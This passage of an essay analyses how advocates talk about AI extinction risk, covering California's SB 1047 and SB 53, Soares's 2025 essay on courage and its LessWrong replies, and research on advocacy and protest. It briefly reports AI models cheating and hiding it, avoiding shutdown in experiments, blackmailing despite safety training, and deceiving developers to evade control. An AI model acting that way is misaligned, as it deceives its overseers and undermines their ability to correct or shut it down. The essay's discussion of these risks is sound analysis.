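The quotations are weak evidence too, partly because neither senator had a vote on SB 1047. Vance made his argument about incumbents at a Senate hearing in July 2024 (Axios, 2024), and Cruz made a similar one about federal bills later that month. Cruz had also clearly heard the claim about extinction. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described companies that hype their products as dangerous, place former employees in government and then applaud a new bureaucracy for preventing everything from bias to "the entire annihilation of the human race".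 He called this regulatory capture, meaning that companies were shaping the rules to protect themselves. Vance also knew about the companies' talk of existential risk, according to GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions*.

Cruz had heard the warnings, but he explained them by what the companies wanted in return. A company that warns of annihilation and requests rules it can accept is easy to suspect. That suspicion would make much less sense if the request were to shut the company down. Soares could therefore argue that Cruz had heard the frank claim only alongside a modest demand. A critic could answer that Cruz also thought the danger itself was absurd, and would have found a drastic demand even more absurd.

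Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass, because it would have been easier to attack and fewer people would have seen it as a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it. He thought the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have, and that they had probably persuaded Newsom to veto it.

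Soares replied that he had wanted a bill that addressed extinction directly and cited the scientists and industry leaders who had warned about it, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the wider conversation, though he admitted that hindsight might be affecting his memory. He thought the actual bill had not helped the conversation and had perhaps harmed it, by implying that annual reports could more or less deal with the problem.

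After Soares conceded this, he and Shlegeris agreed on more than they seemed to. Both men's arguments favoured the milder bill if the goal was to pass a law in 2024. For preparing politicians to pass much stronger laws later, a frank bill that failed might have been worth more than a vague one that failed, but it might also have been worth less than a vague one that passed. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law.

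### Why the veto cannot settle it

Both theories predict that the actual bill would fail, one because it asked for too much and the other because it explained too little. If each theory gave it a 60% chance of failing, then by Bayes' rule its failure should not change a listener's odds between them. Soares acknowledges that the evidence did not favor either his view or his friend's.

The final decision was also Newsom's alone. His stated objections would still have applied if Wiener had softened the bill slightly but kept regulating models by size, which counts a little against the friend. But more talk of extinction probably would not have persuaded a governor who wanted empirical evidence, because extinction is the harm for which such evidence is hardest to produce. His stated reasons may also not have been his real ones.

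Most importantly, how much a bill demands is separate from how frankly it describes the danger. A bill that names extinction can still ask for very little. The drafter complained mainly about how much SB 1047 demanded, while Soares objected to both its demands and its description of the danger. To separate the effects of the two, someone would have to send similar governors four versions of the bill, combining strong or weak demands with frank or guarded wording.

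### SB 53

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which had weaker requirements and slightly franker language than SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to develop policy for the most advanced models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener told legislators that he had built parts of the group's report into SB 53. The Senate approved an early version 37–0, and Newsom signed the final one on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

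SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. According to a digest from the California Legislature, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects employees who report safety violations. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's mandatory audits, shutdown requirement and general ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

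This supports the friend's view that a milder bill could succeed. But SB 53 was in one way more open than its predecessor. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes an AI model evading the control of its developer or user, and a company may have to report a model that deceives it in order to get around its controls. Legislators could evidently vote for language like this without embarrassment. (Its threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, is still a very long way from extinction.)

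Several other factors confound the comparison. By 2025 AI was more capable, several companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Newsom's own experts had also recommended much of its approach, which probably made it harder for him to veto. The law's success would not answer the complaint for Soares either, since he feared that politicians would mistake a reporting requirement for a solution.

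### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

Some famous scientists campaigned for SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Scientists often worry that endorsing a particular policy will make them look like politicians and that people will then stop trusting them about the facts.

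John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,235 American adults. Each read a Facebook post in which a fictional climate scientist did one of six things: reported a finding, explained the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, or called for more nuclear power. People found him about equally credible in the first five cases and less credible when he advocated nuclear power. Even then, their trust in climate scientists as a group did not detectably change.

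So which policy he chose seems to have mattered more than choosing one at all. Perhaps readers disliked nuclear power, or didn't see a climate scientist as an authority on it. The experiment could also have missed a modest loss of credibility, because with about 206 people per post, comparing two posts would reliably detect only differences of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. And no one in the study replied to the scientist, whereas Hinton's critics do reply to him.

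In later surveys, the public mostly seems happy for scientists to get involved in policy. In 2021, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues found that majorities in Germany and the United States supported policy advocacy by climate researchers. A larger team she helped lead surveyed almost 72,000 people in 68 countries and reported in 2025 that 52% wanted scientists more involved in policymaking, while 23% did not. People who approve of this in principle may still object when a scientist recommends something they hate.

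Taking sides in an election is much riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later ran an experiment with 4,260 Americans in which some learned of the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles on COVID-19 vaccines, and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement had little effect on participants' views of the candidates.

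This suggests that a scientist worried about AI can support safety tests with little risk to their credibility, but would put it at risk by tying the cause to a party. The effect of calling for a halt to all work on the most advanced AI is harder to predict. That is a much bigger demand than limits on coal plants, but readers may not find it as unwelcome as nuclear power. None of these experiments measured the effect on legislators, who may care less about whether a scientist seems trustworthy than about who will be angry if the bill passes.

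### Do radicals help moderates?

Even if blunt advocates hurt their own standing, they might help more cautious colleagues. In the 1980s, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights groups had risen sharply during the 1960s, as more militant groups became prominent. Donors may have preferred to deal with the moderates. When radicals change how much support their movement's moderates receive, it is called a radical flank effect. The effect is positive when moderates gain support, as they did here, and negative when they lose it because people judge the whole movement by its radicals.

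Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda. Support for the moderates rose when the second group used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not account for the increase.

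This is a problem for anyone who hopes that blunt talk about extinction will make modest bills look reasonable. An advocate who calmly asks a senator for a worldwide ban on superhuman AI is making a radical demand through ordinary tactics, so the experiments give little reason to think this would help moderates. They don't show that it would hurt moderates either. Members of Stop AI, a small protest group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, which is closer to the behaviour that helped moderates in the experiments.

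It probably wouldn't help Stop AI, though. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protesters did things like block highways or vandalise property. The two sets of results are compatible, since radicals can make themselves unpopular while making more moderate groups in the same movement more popular.

A study of real protests had a similar result. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the study had no comparison group, because everybody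 in Britain could hear about the protests, and a United Nations climate conference was also in the news that week. Greater support for a charity also does not necessarily mean greater support for a law.

Both forms of the effect may have affected SB 1047. Opponents who called its supporters "doomers" were using the radicals to discredit the moderates. Wiener, meanwhile, pointed out to Lofgren that his bill was less invasive than a licensing system, which Sam Altman, the head of a leading AI company, had recommended to the Senate in 2023. Altman's stronger demand let Wiener present his bill as moderate.

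### MIRI chooses bluntness

In May 2024, the month the Senate first passed SB 1047, MIRI published a communications strategy by Gretta Duleba, who managed its outreach. The institute had spent most of its existence on technical research, but it had lost hope that this work would succeed in time. Its new goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

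Duleba argued against modest bills on the grounds that policymakers form coalitions by trading concessions, so a law meant to keep humanity alive would probably be weakened until it no longer worked. MIRI expected strong enough laws only if policymakers truly understood that superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. It wanted to shatter the Overton window rather than shift it. It therefore planned to say directly what it believed, because it thought audiences were tired of political posturing and could tell when someone was manipulating them.

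The amendments to SB 1047 fit her prediction fairly well. But compromise defeats the purpose only if a weak law is nearly worthless. Someone who thinks audits and incident reports would noticeably reduce the danger, or make the next law easier to pass, has good reason to accept a weak law. MIRI's strategy makes most sense for people who share its view that almost nothing short of a halt will work, and many people who fear extinction from AI don't share that view.

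A halt also requires far more political support than a reporting law, so MIRI could fail for years without learning whether its message was wrong or just early. Soares and Yudkowsky had started writing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* earlier in 2024. They would soon ask officials and public figures to endorse it, which would at least show MIRI how people reacted to the message.

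## The 2025 argument for courage and the replies to it

On 27 June 2025, less than three months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Soares, of MIRI, posted "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger" on LessWrong. He wanted people who fear AI to say what they believe, "loudly and often", even if they work in policy, and he thought many of them were being far too cowardly. The essay started a long argument in the comments. Most commenters also took the risk of extinction seriously, so they argued less about whether the danger is real than about how to convince others of it.

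### What Soares was claiming

The essay moves quickly between stories, advice and accusations. During an exchange with Shlegeris, Soares split it into separate claims, which come to roughly this:

1. People whose real worry is one danger, such as a reckless race to superintelligence, often talk about another, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, perhaps because they think it will go down better.
2. The milder danger is often no easier for listeners to accept.
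3. Naming the real danger while signalling that it is shameful and weird is not a fair test of how listeners would take it.
4. Time spent on the milder danger is time lost for the real one.
5. Talking about the milder danger confuses listeners who are trying to work out what is going on.
6. It can make enemies of people who agree about the biggest danger but disagree about how to handle smaller ones.
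7. Listeners can tell that the speaker is holding something back.
8. Speakers mistake their own discomfort for a forecast that listeners will reject them.

The last claim implies that much of the caution in policy work is nervousness about speaking up. Geiger and Swim's research on climate change gives this some support, since people who underestimated how many others shared their concern were less willing to talk about it. But people may also be uncomfortable because they correctly expect a bad reception, for example if they have already tried talking to a senator about superintelligence and it went badly.

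Soares argued that a bill that looks like ordinary regulation can make enemies, because a senator who privately fears superintelligence but dislikes regulating ordinary products may fight it. He also thought that advocates who talk only about bioweapons use up credibility, because they may have to come back a year later and say that everyone is on track to die.

The first claim requires guessing at people's motives, because plenty of people in Washington care about bioweapons for their own sake. Soares asked whether they would still put bioweapons first if the whole world agreed that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. He bet that they wouldn't, but he offered little evidence. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon and sends drones after the survivors. Another commenter had noticed that even the people who had already published that scenario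 used softer phrases when discussing it, such as AI that "could move against humans".

Soares gave examples of sentences he would call courageous or cowardly. Some are shortened here.

| Courageous | Cowardly, from someone who thinks the danger is large |
|---|---|
| "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky" and humanity shouldn't be in it. | Surely we all agree that AI shouldn't help terrorists make bioweapons. |
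| "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." | The chance may be tiny, but the stakes are so high that it deserves attention anyway. |
| Nobody should be allowed to race to superintelligence, but I'm building it because I think I'll do it better than the next guy. | "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk", so they should manage that risk. |

Someone who thinks the chance is tiny can use the middle sentence on the right without being cowardly. The AI developer in the bottom left is being open, although Soares found the behaviour itself a bit cowardly. His test is whether speakers plainly name what they see as the key issue, rather than whether they alarm the listener as much as they can. He added that people who are hopeful only because they expect humanity to change course should still say that its present course leads to disaster.

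One commenter noticed that the courageous examples all use "I", while the cowardly ones tend to tell listeners what they must already agree with or care about. If listeners preferred the courageous examples, they might be responding to the lack of pressure rather than to the mention of death.

Another problem with asking people to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is that they constantly hear such arguments from conspiracy theorists, sellers of alternative medicine and others, and learn to ignore them. A commenter warned that people could ignore AI risk advocates for the same reason. Soares agreed that the argument does damage, and said that hardly anyone who had studied the question thought the chance was really small. Others objected that they knew of educated sceptics who put it at around 1% or below.

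### Manner and content

Soares's essay opens with how people speak, although most of his list is about what they say. He argued that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so a speaker who acts as if the belief is shameful teaches them to treat it as shameful too. In MIRI's original wording, speakers were to share their concerns "as if they're obvious and sensible". Soares later revised this, and in the version on MIRI's own site they do so while "remembering how straightforward and sensible and widely supported the key elements are".

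He also explained in a footnote that by cowardice he meant the content, "not the tone or demeanor", and accepted that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. The footnote links to his replies in the comments, so he must have added it after the argument had begun. Another footnote describes a courageous speaker who is perfectly polite, and who tells a senator what they believe, says the senator doesn't have to agree, offers to go through the reasons, and suggests working together in the meantime on whatever they both want.

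Shlegeris had objected to the word "obvious". He agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, and thought a relaxed speaker makes it easier for listeners to voice their real objections. But listeners may already agree with a claim, reject it, have heard of it and feel unsure, or never have thought about it. If a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, is an ideologue, or doesn't know how many people disagree. They also lose a natural chance to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask why anyone believes it.

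His alternative was to state the concern plainly while saying which parts are harder to accept. He tries to convey that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". He learned to do this partly from a talk he gave in the hope that the audience would push back. A blogger criticised him for treating weird beliefs as obvious.

Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to fake certainty or to condescend. He was concerned about people who become too absorbed in their own community's disputes. An advocate who has spent years arguing over whether the chance of catastrophe is 25% or 90% may give an elected official a hesitant answer, although people on both sides of that dispute think the situation is reckless. Soares wanted such advocates to start by saying that it is reckless. Shlegeris doubted that this problem was common, and said he knew nobody who spoke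 timidly to officials for that reason. Another commenter suspected that advocates hedge because they fear their position is unpalatable. If so, reminding them of what they are sure about won't help much, and they would need evidence that officials can tolerate hearing their position.

Almost nobody in the thread defended sounding ashamed. One commenter recalled that talking about AI dangers in an ashamed way had rarely if ever gone well, and that people had told them it came across as "intellectual smartass" rather than concerned. This is one person's account, but it suggests that sounding embarrassed may not even make a speaker seem modest.

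Soares also advised speakers to cite eminent people who share their concern, by asking dismissive listeners what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and most cited researchers don't. He thought policy advocates conceded too much by treating the views of sceptics such as Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, as the consensus. One reply was that many experts disagree with the ones he cites and that listeners can spot cherry-picking. Another was that an appeal to authority seems suspicious when someone has asked for an explanation. Soares's question works best as an answer to "only cranks believe this", which a few eminent believers are enough to refute, but using it to answer "why would AI do that?" evades the question.

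### The dinner and the endorsements

Soares's best-known piece of evidence is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied by describing much bigger worries about "recursive self-improvement and superintelligence wiping us completely off the map", which the official thought might start within three years. (Recursive self-improvement means AI making itself more and more capable.) The guests told Soares afterwards that they were surprised. He said they had been much braver in later meetings, and that this seemed to him to have good effects.

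The story supports the claim that a milder danger isn't always easier to accept, and it shows what the guests nearly missed. It doesn't show that blunt speech persuades anyone, because the official was already worried and nobody at the table had been blunt. Shlegeris similarly said the story is evidence about which beliefs are well received rather than about how to express them. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most officials. Some of Soares's acquaintances suspected that such officials say what their supporters want to hear, and he couldn't share enough details of these dinners to rule that out.

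Nate Soares could share how people had responded when he and Yudkowsky asked them to endorse their very blunt book. MIRI's essay describes fairly openly who turned them down.

| Whom they approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Celebrities they emailed cold, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| A group of media personalities | Said they don't really endorse books, though many offered an interview |
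| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
| People they reached through loose connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry | Most gave a solid endorsement |

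The national security figure is the most useful because Soares says how many people he asked. Without that number, readers can't tell whether ten endorsements came from twelve requests or a thousand. But he asked only seven people. Even if they had been a random sample of such professionals, five successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. They weren't a random sample, and with six groups to look at, one or two were likely to do better than the rest.

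In the last row, Soares couldn't recall an approach that had failed, but he thought there were probably a few. The authors had tried to keep a table of all their attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos". A LessWrong moderator who featured the essay on the site, and who regretted having been too cautious in the past, still found the argument only moderately convincing because so much depended on how the authors had collected the praise. Soares also wrote that the endorsements would have been surprising even if he had cherry-picked them as hard as possible, because "you usually just can't find cherries like those". That's reasonable, because if no respectable person were willing to endorse the idea, selection couldn't have produced an endorsement from Bernanke.

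The endorsements are good evidence that some eminent people will publicly associate themselves with a blunt warning, but weaker evidence that bluntness helped, because nobody sent the same people a hedged version. People can also endorse a book without believing the claim in its title. Many of those Soares approached said that this was an important issue people should be discussing, and someone who puts the risk at 2% could say that sincerely.

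Policy advocates most need the support of elected officials, but none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so in public. Soares saw this as a sign that the conversation still had to happen. It is also what a cautious advocate would expect if officials thought that voters or colleagues would punish them for agreeing.

The drafter of SB 1047 who had rejected Soares's advice was a friend of his, and was helping him judge which endorsements would impress people in Washington. As the endorsements came in, the friend admitted that they were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of the Overton window. This reluctant concession from someone who had disagreed with Soares is stronger evidence than his own enthusiasm, but the friend added that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

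Other evidence was ambiguous. In January 2025, Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, and sounded rather dismissive. Vance, by then vice president, was asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Some of Soares's friends took both remarks as bad signs, while he took them as good ones because the two men were engaging with the real issue. Either reading is possible. But if a dismissive question and a worried answer both count as progress, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Soares's theory would be easier to test if he specified that in advance.

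### How to speak and whether to

One commenter disagreed with Soares about many things but strongly endorsed his advice about shame. They didn't believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but they thought a speaker could be equally unashamed of a weaker position, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. They advised people to find the position they do have courage in and speak from there. However, they accepted this only as advice on *how* to share concerns, and they weren't convinced that people always should share them.

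Soares's essay recommends both speaking up and speaking without shame, and the arguments for the two are different. A staffer at a think tank might agree that apologising for the word "extinction" is always a mistake, and still decide not to raise the subject in a meeting about export controls. Shlegeris thought the essay came close to saying that people should always pitch an issue to politicians as they themselves see it, regardless of the audience. He called the strong version of that claim obviously false, though perhaps good advice for many people he and Soares knew.

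Soares suggested that people unsure whether the risk is 25% or 90% could confidently say that "this is ridiculous and should stop". A commenter who took the 25% perspective said they couldn't honestly broadcast that, because there are many ways a movement to stop AI could make things much worse. They compared it to Iranian leftists confidently arguing that the Shah's regime was ridiculous and should stop. The leftists were right in a sense, but a great deal depended on how the regime ended.

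Some invented numbers show why a person's estimate of the risk matters here. Suppose a well-run halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by four-fifths, and a botched one would raise it, say by driving development into secret military projects. For someone who starts at 25%, a good halt lowers the risk to 5%, and a botched one might raise it to 40%. Calling for a halt then reduces the risk only if the chance of a good one is above about 43%. For someone who starts at 90%, a botched halt can add at most ten percentage points. If it raises the risk to 95% and a good one lowers it to 18%, a 7% chance of a good halt is enough.

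Another commenter replied that many people in this position end up misleading outsiders. According to this commenter, they privately think the situation is crazy and would of course stop AI if they could, though the details of a halt matter, but in public they say that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with some safeguards. The first commenter admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to say the "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this" part more consistently.

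Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of catastrophe can say so, add that no sane civilisation would accept that risk, and admit that they don't know whether a halt would work. That seems better than choosing between calling for a stop and saying nothing. It is open in the sense that matters to Soares, and it gives a senator something to ask about.

Shlegeris thought the drafters of SB 1047 would happily say that AI companies ridiculously lack the kind of constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. Soares applied a similar standard to that sentence and still found it evasive. He compared it to talking about "gravity risks" when a car is hurtling towards a cliff. He also complained that phrases like "extreme risks" let people pretend that the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday. He was right about the vagueness, but his comparison assumes that the car will go over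 the cliff, which is in dispute. Someone who thinks it has a one-in-four chance of going over would be accurate in calling that a risk.

A commenter answered Soares's complaint about modest bills by noting that climate activists can demand an end to most carbon emissions and still support subsidies for solar power. Other politicians may support the subsidies without sharing the activists' fears, as is normal in politics. The polite senator-whisperer in Soares's own argument also proposes cooperating where interests overlap. An advocate can therefore be open without asking for something drastic, but may have to explain why they are asking for so little.

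### Who changed minds in Washington

Even if officials had become more receptive by 2025, advocates may not deserve the credit. Shlegeris thought the Overton window in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which made people more willing to hear the arguments and to admit they sympathized with them.

Soares thought this was partly true but doubted that it was the main cause, for several reasons. He had started meeting congressional staffers in the summer of 2023, and he proposed the book to Yudkowsky largely because of their reception. The dinner took place before OpenAI announced o3, an unusually good reasoning model, and before the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a cheap rival model in January 2025. He agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but said that officials had already been receptive "in ways that shocked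 onlookers". He also thought that stories of AI cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown in experiments, mattered at least as much as new capabilities, and that officials knew these stories because blunt people had spent years bringing them to congressional offices.

These dates count against the idea that nothing changed until 2025, but they don't rule out AI capability as the cause, because ChatGPT had already been out for half a year when Soares met his first staffers. The two explanations could also both be true. A startling new system makes a warning more believable, but someone still has to deliver the warning. A fair test would compare offices that blunt advocates visited with offices that cautious ones visited during the same months, and Soares had no such comparison.

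A commenter who had co-written a report for policymakers, mostly in 2023, gave a third account. The report's writers had met fierce resistance behind the scenes when they tried to include the word "extinction", and even "AGI". The commenter said that advocates could push only so far at that time before it became counterproductive, but that by mid-2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously, where it had once been hard to find even one person who did. The commenter mostly credited *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner that almost no mainstream outlet had reported on but that everyone in the relevant circles had read.

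This suggests that caution was right in 2023 and wrong in 2025, so Soares and his critics could each be right about their own period. On this account, an argument changed people's minds, rather than a new model. But Aschenbrenner argued that AGI was coming soon and that the United States had to build it before China did. If his essays changed minds, they may have spread the belief that AI is powerful faster than the belief that it could kill everyone, and Grace's game shows how badly that can turn out.

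Public openness to a warning can also fade. One commenter said Greta Thunberg's furious "How dare you" speech on climate change had an impact in 2019 but thought it wouldn't now. The commenter suspected that officials praised Soares's book only in private for this reason, since a politician who expects concern about AI risk to pass has little reason to go on record.

### Being ignored or being ridiculed

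Another comment described two ways advocates can fail. They can lose the argument, if a bold claim gets a lot of attention but most of it is mockery, and powerful enemies convince almost everyone else. Or they can be ignored, because politicians who find the logic sound may notice that no other politician seems to care and prefer not to go first. The commenter thought that in 2025 boldness was worth the greater risk of mockery because it made neglect less likely, as long as advocates didn't block traffic.

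Whether it is depends on how much ridicule costs. Suppose that a cautious campaign has a 10% chance of starting a real debate and would win 60% of such debates, while a bold one has a 50% chance but would win only 30%. The bold campaign succeeds 15% of the time and the cautious one 6%. But the bold campaign also loses in public 35% of the time, against 4%. If a public loss does L times as much harm as a win does good, boldness is better when

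0.15 − 0.35L > 0.06 − 0.04L

which means when L is below about 0.29. With these made-up figures, advocates should be bold if ridicule fades, and cautious if it sets the cause back by even a third of what a win would gain.

The little evidence there is suggests that ridicule can fade. People in the White House press room laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction in March 2023, and two months later the press secretary answered a question about extinction soberly. But the people who signed the statement on extinction risk in between weren't the ones who had been laughed at, so listeners may come to take the risk seriously sooner than they do the person they ridiculed for warning about it.

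The same commenter thought confidence might even reduce the risk of mockery, because people whose position seems extreme have to prove their case, and which position seems extreme depends partly on who acts as if they are in the majority. As support, the commenter cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement and 12% disagreed. This argument again relies on pluralistic ignorance, which a bold speaker would correct. However, that would work only while the speaker's claim was close to what the majority believes, and agreeing that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority is much weaker than agreeing that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone.

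### Recruiting people for other reasons

A newcomer to the forum, a biomedical graduate who had found it through the 2023 extinction statement, argued that advocates should begin with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and build momentum before mentioning extinction, because ordinary people feel powerless and have grown tired of dire warnings.

Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, replied that they used to believe this. They had expected people who joined over other issues to become concerned about extinction, just as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals, but the approach didn't work. They recalled getting "literally zero uptake" from a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", which had 80,000 members and whose organisers had agreed to share PauseAI's material.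 Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

The organiser now wanted extinction at the front of everything PauseAI did. When the group protested against what it saw as Google DeepMind's breach of safety commitments from a summit in Seoul, the signs, speeches and even a comic sketch all presented extinction as a major reason to care. The newcomer said this had changed their mind a little.

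One Facebook group is a small test, and artists who wanted to protect their copyright may have had better options than PauseAI. Nobody posted an extinction message to a similar group for comparison. The organiser's experience also conflicts with *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, where existential risk mobilised people least. However, that test measured readers' inclinations, whereas the organiser counted people who turned up.

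People seem to join PauseAI for many reasons, whatever the group says. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, written by a PauseAI volunteer, estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The group still tries to make extinction its main message to politicians and journalists. When someone raises data centers, its members stick to the facts and steer the conversation back to extinction. Talking openly about extinction evidently doesn't drive away everyone who came for something else, but a group like this could drift into opposing AI in general.

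### Condemning the people who build AI

The fiercest argument in the discussion of MIRI's essay began when the psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that Soares hadn't gone far enough. Miller wrote that people who say AI companies are endangering every child on Earth must also be willing to call the people who lead, fund and work for those companies evil. Parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, he argued, so advocates who stay on friendly terms with AI developers will seem not to believe what they are saying. He wanted to stigmatise and ostracise developers, then offer them redemption if they left and blew the whistle.

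Miller had already proposed the strategy in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), which predicts that a global movement stigmatising AI researchers, companies and funders would make AGI much less likely to arrive by 2043.

His argument resembles Soares's claim that modest bills look fishy, because both rest on the idea that listeners check whether a speaker's behaviour fits the size of the danger. But his argument adds blame, and a speaker can be open without blaming anyone, just as a doctor can tell a patient that smoking will kill him without calling tobacco workers wicked.

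Several people who were as worried as Miller wouldn't join him in calling individuals evil. One commenter, TsviBT, was happy to condemn the industry and some of its leaders, but thought that calling a person evil closes off communication and makes it harder for them to change gradually. Miller answered that ten years of friendly communication had achieved nothing. Another commenter, Ben, believed that most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, but he distinguished doing evil from being evil, and worried about how much he would owe anyone he wrongly called evil. Miller thought Ben was using a euphemism.

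Two people who work at AI companies replied. Drake, who works on making AI more capable at Anthropic, thought his work reduced existential risk overall, but gave a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake. He wanted critics to condemn particular acts, such as breaking commitments or making cowardly statements to win favour. He added that everyone would be much safer if only evil people could bring about the end of the world. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected after the thread turned to Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, which had killed much of Barak's extended family. He said such comparisons did not make him want to talk to the people who made them, and he expected the tactic to work about as well as it has for militant animal rights groups. Someone replied that if the danger is as large as many commenters believed, it is hard to avoid concluding that people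 in Barak's position are doing extreme harm.

The historical evidence was mostly lists of examples. Miller cited the campaigns against slavery, vivisection and landmines, all of which attached shame to what they opposed. A commenter called Knight replied that meat-eaters ignore vegans who call them murderers, and that nobody had shamed the developers of nuclear weapons into stopping. Such lists are weak evidence, because successful movements used many tactics at once and people forget the movements that shamed others and failed. Knight made a better argument about timing, saying that when a small minority calls the majority's behaviour evil, onlookers have to decide which side is bad and may well decide it is the minority. Miller replied that most people already worried about AI and didn't realise how many others did. Knight came to agree in part, but still advised targeting only the chief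 executives.

Barak's reaction may be the most useful evidence, although he is one person. He took the risk seriously, worked on reducing it and had already ordered Soares's book. Condemnation seems likely to alienate people like him first, since a developer who thinks the danger is nonsense can ignore it. It is unclear whether condemnation wins more support elsewhere, and nobody in the thread had evidence from ordinary voters.

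Milder forms of blame also divide people. In *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a discussion among effective altruists, one critic called the group's protests juvenile and unlikely to build necessary bridges. The critic remembered protesters calling the heads of AI companies evil, but a video showed them shouting that the companies sucked and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "reckless". Another participant thought this was pretty tame for a protest chant. Listeners can also examine the claim that somebody is reckless by asking what risk that person is taking and with whose permission.

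### Staying grounded

The Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 22-word extinction statement, gives more conventional advice. Its *How to discuss AI Risks* tells people to begin with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, instead of "jumping headfirst" into existential risk. It also advises them to listen first, avoid hyperbole, admit what they don't know and offer some hope. It recommends pointing to things that have already happened, such as deepfake frauds and AI models that resorted to blackmail despite safety training. From there, it says, it is a small step to future systems that can do far more. *Talking to friends and the public*, by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, similarly suggests starting with whatever the listener already cares about, and comparing AI to climate change for someone who worries about the environment.

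This is mostly different from the caution that Soares was attacking, though it sounds similar. The center wants people to drop the phrase "existential risk" because it is jargon, and suggests "human extinction" as one replacement. Its short version of the argument is that AI may soon be far smarter than people, and there is a good chance we won't be able to control it. Soares could hardly call that cowardly. Speakers who believe that AI will probably kill everyone can also say so while avoiding hyperbole, because hyperbole means saying more than one thinks is true.

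They differ mainly over the order. The center's approach of starting with deepfakes and moving on to extinction suits a long conversation with a friend, where listening first does no harm and the friend can ask questions. A staffer with fifteen minutes may spend the whole meeting on deepfakes, and will then remember that as the reason for the visit.

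## Direct evidence from lawmakers and audiences, 2024 to mid-2026

ControlAI advises members of the public to start with whatever a friend already cares about. But when its own staff met British lawmakers, they raised extinction early, asked each lawmaker to support a public statement that used the word, and counted how many agreed. These briefings are some of the best evidence of how real listeners respond to openness, because advocates on both sides of the dispute have rarely collected numbers.

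### Forty-five minutes with a lawmaker

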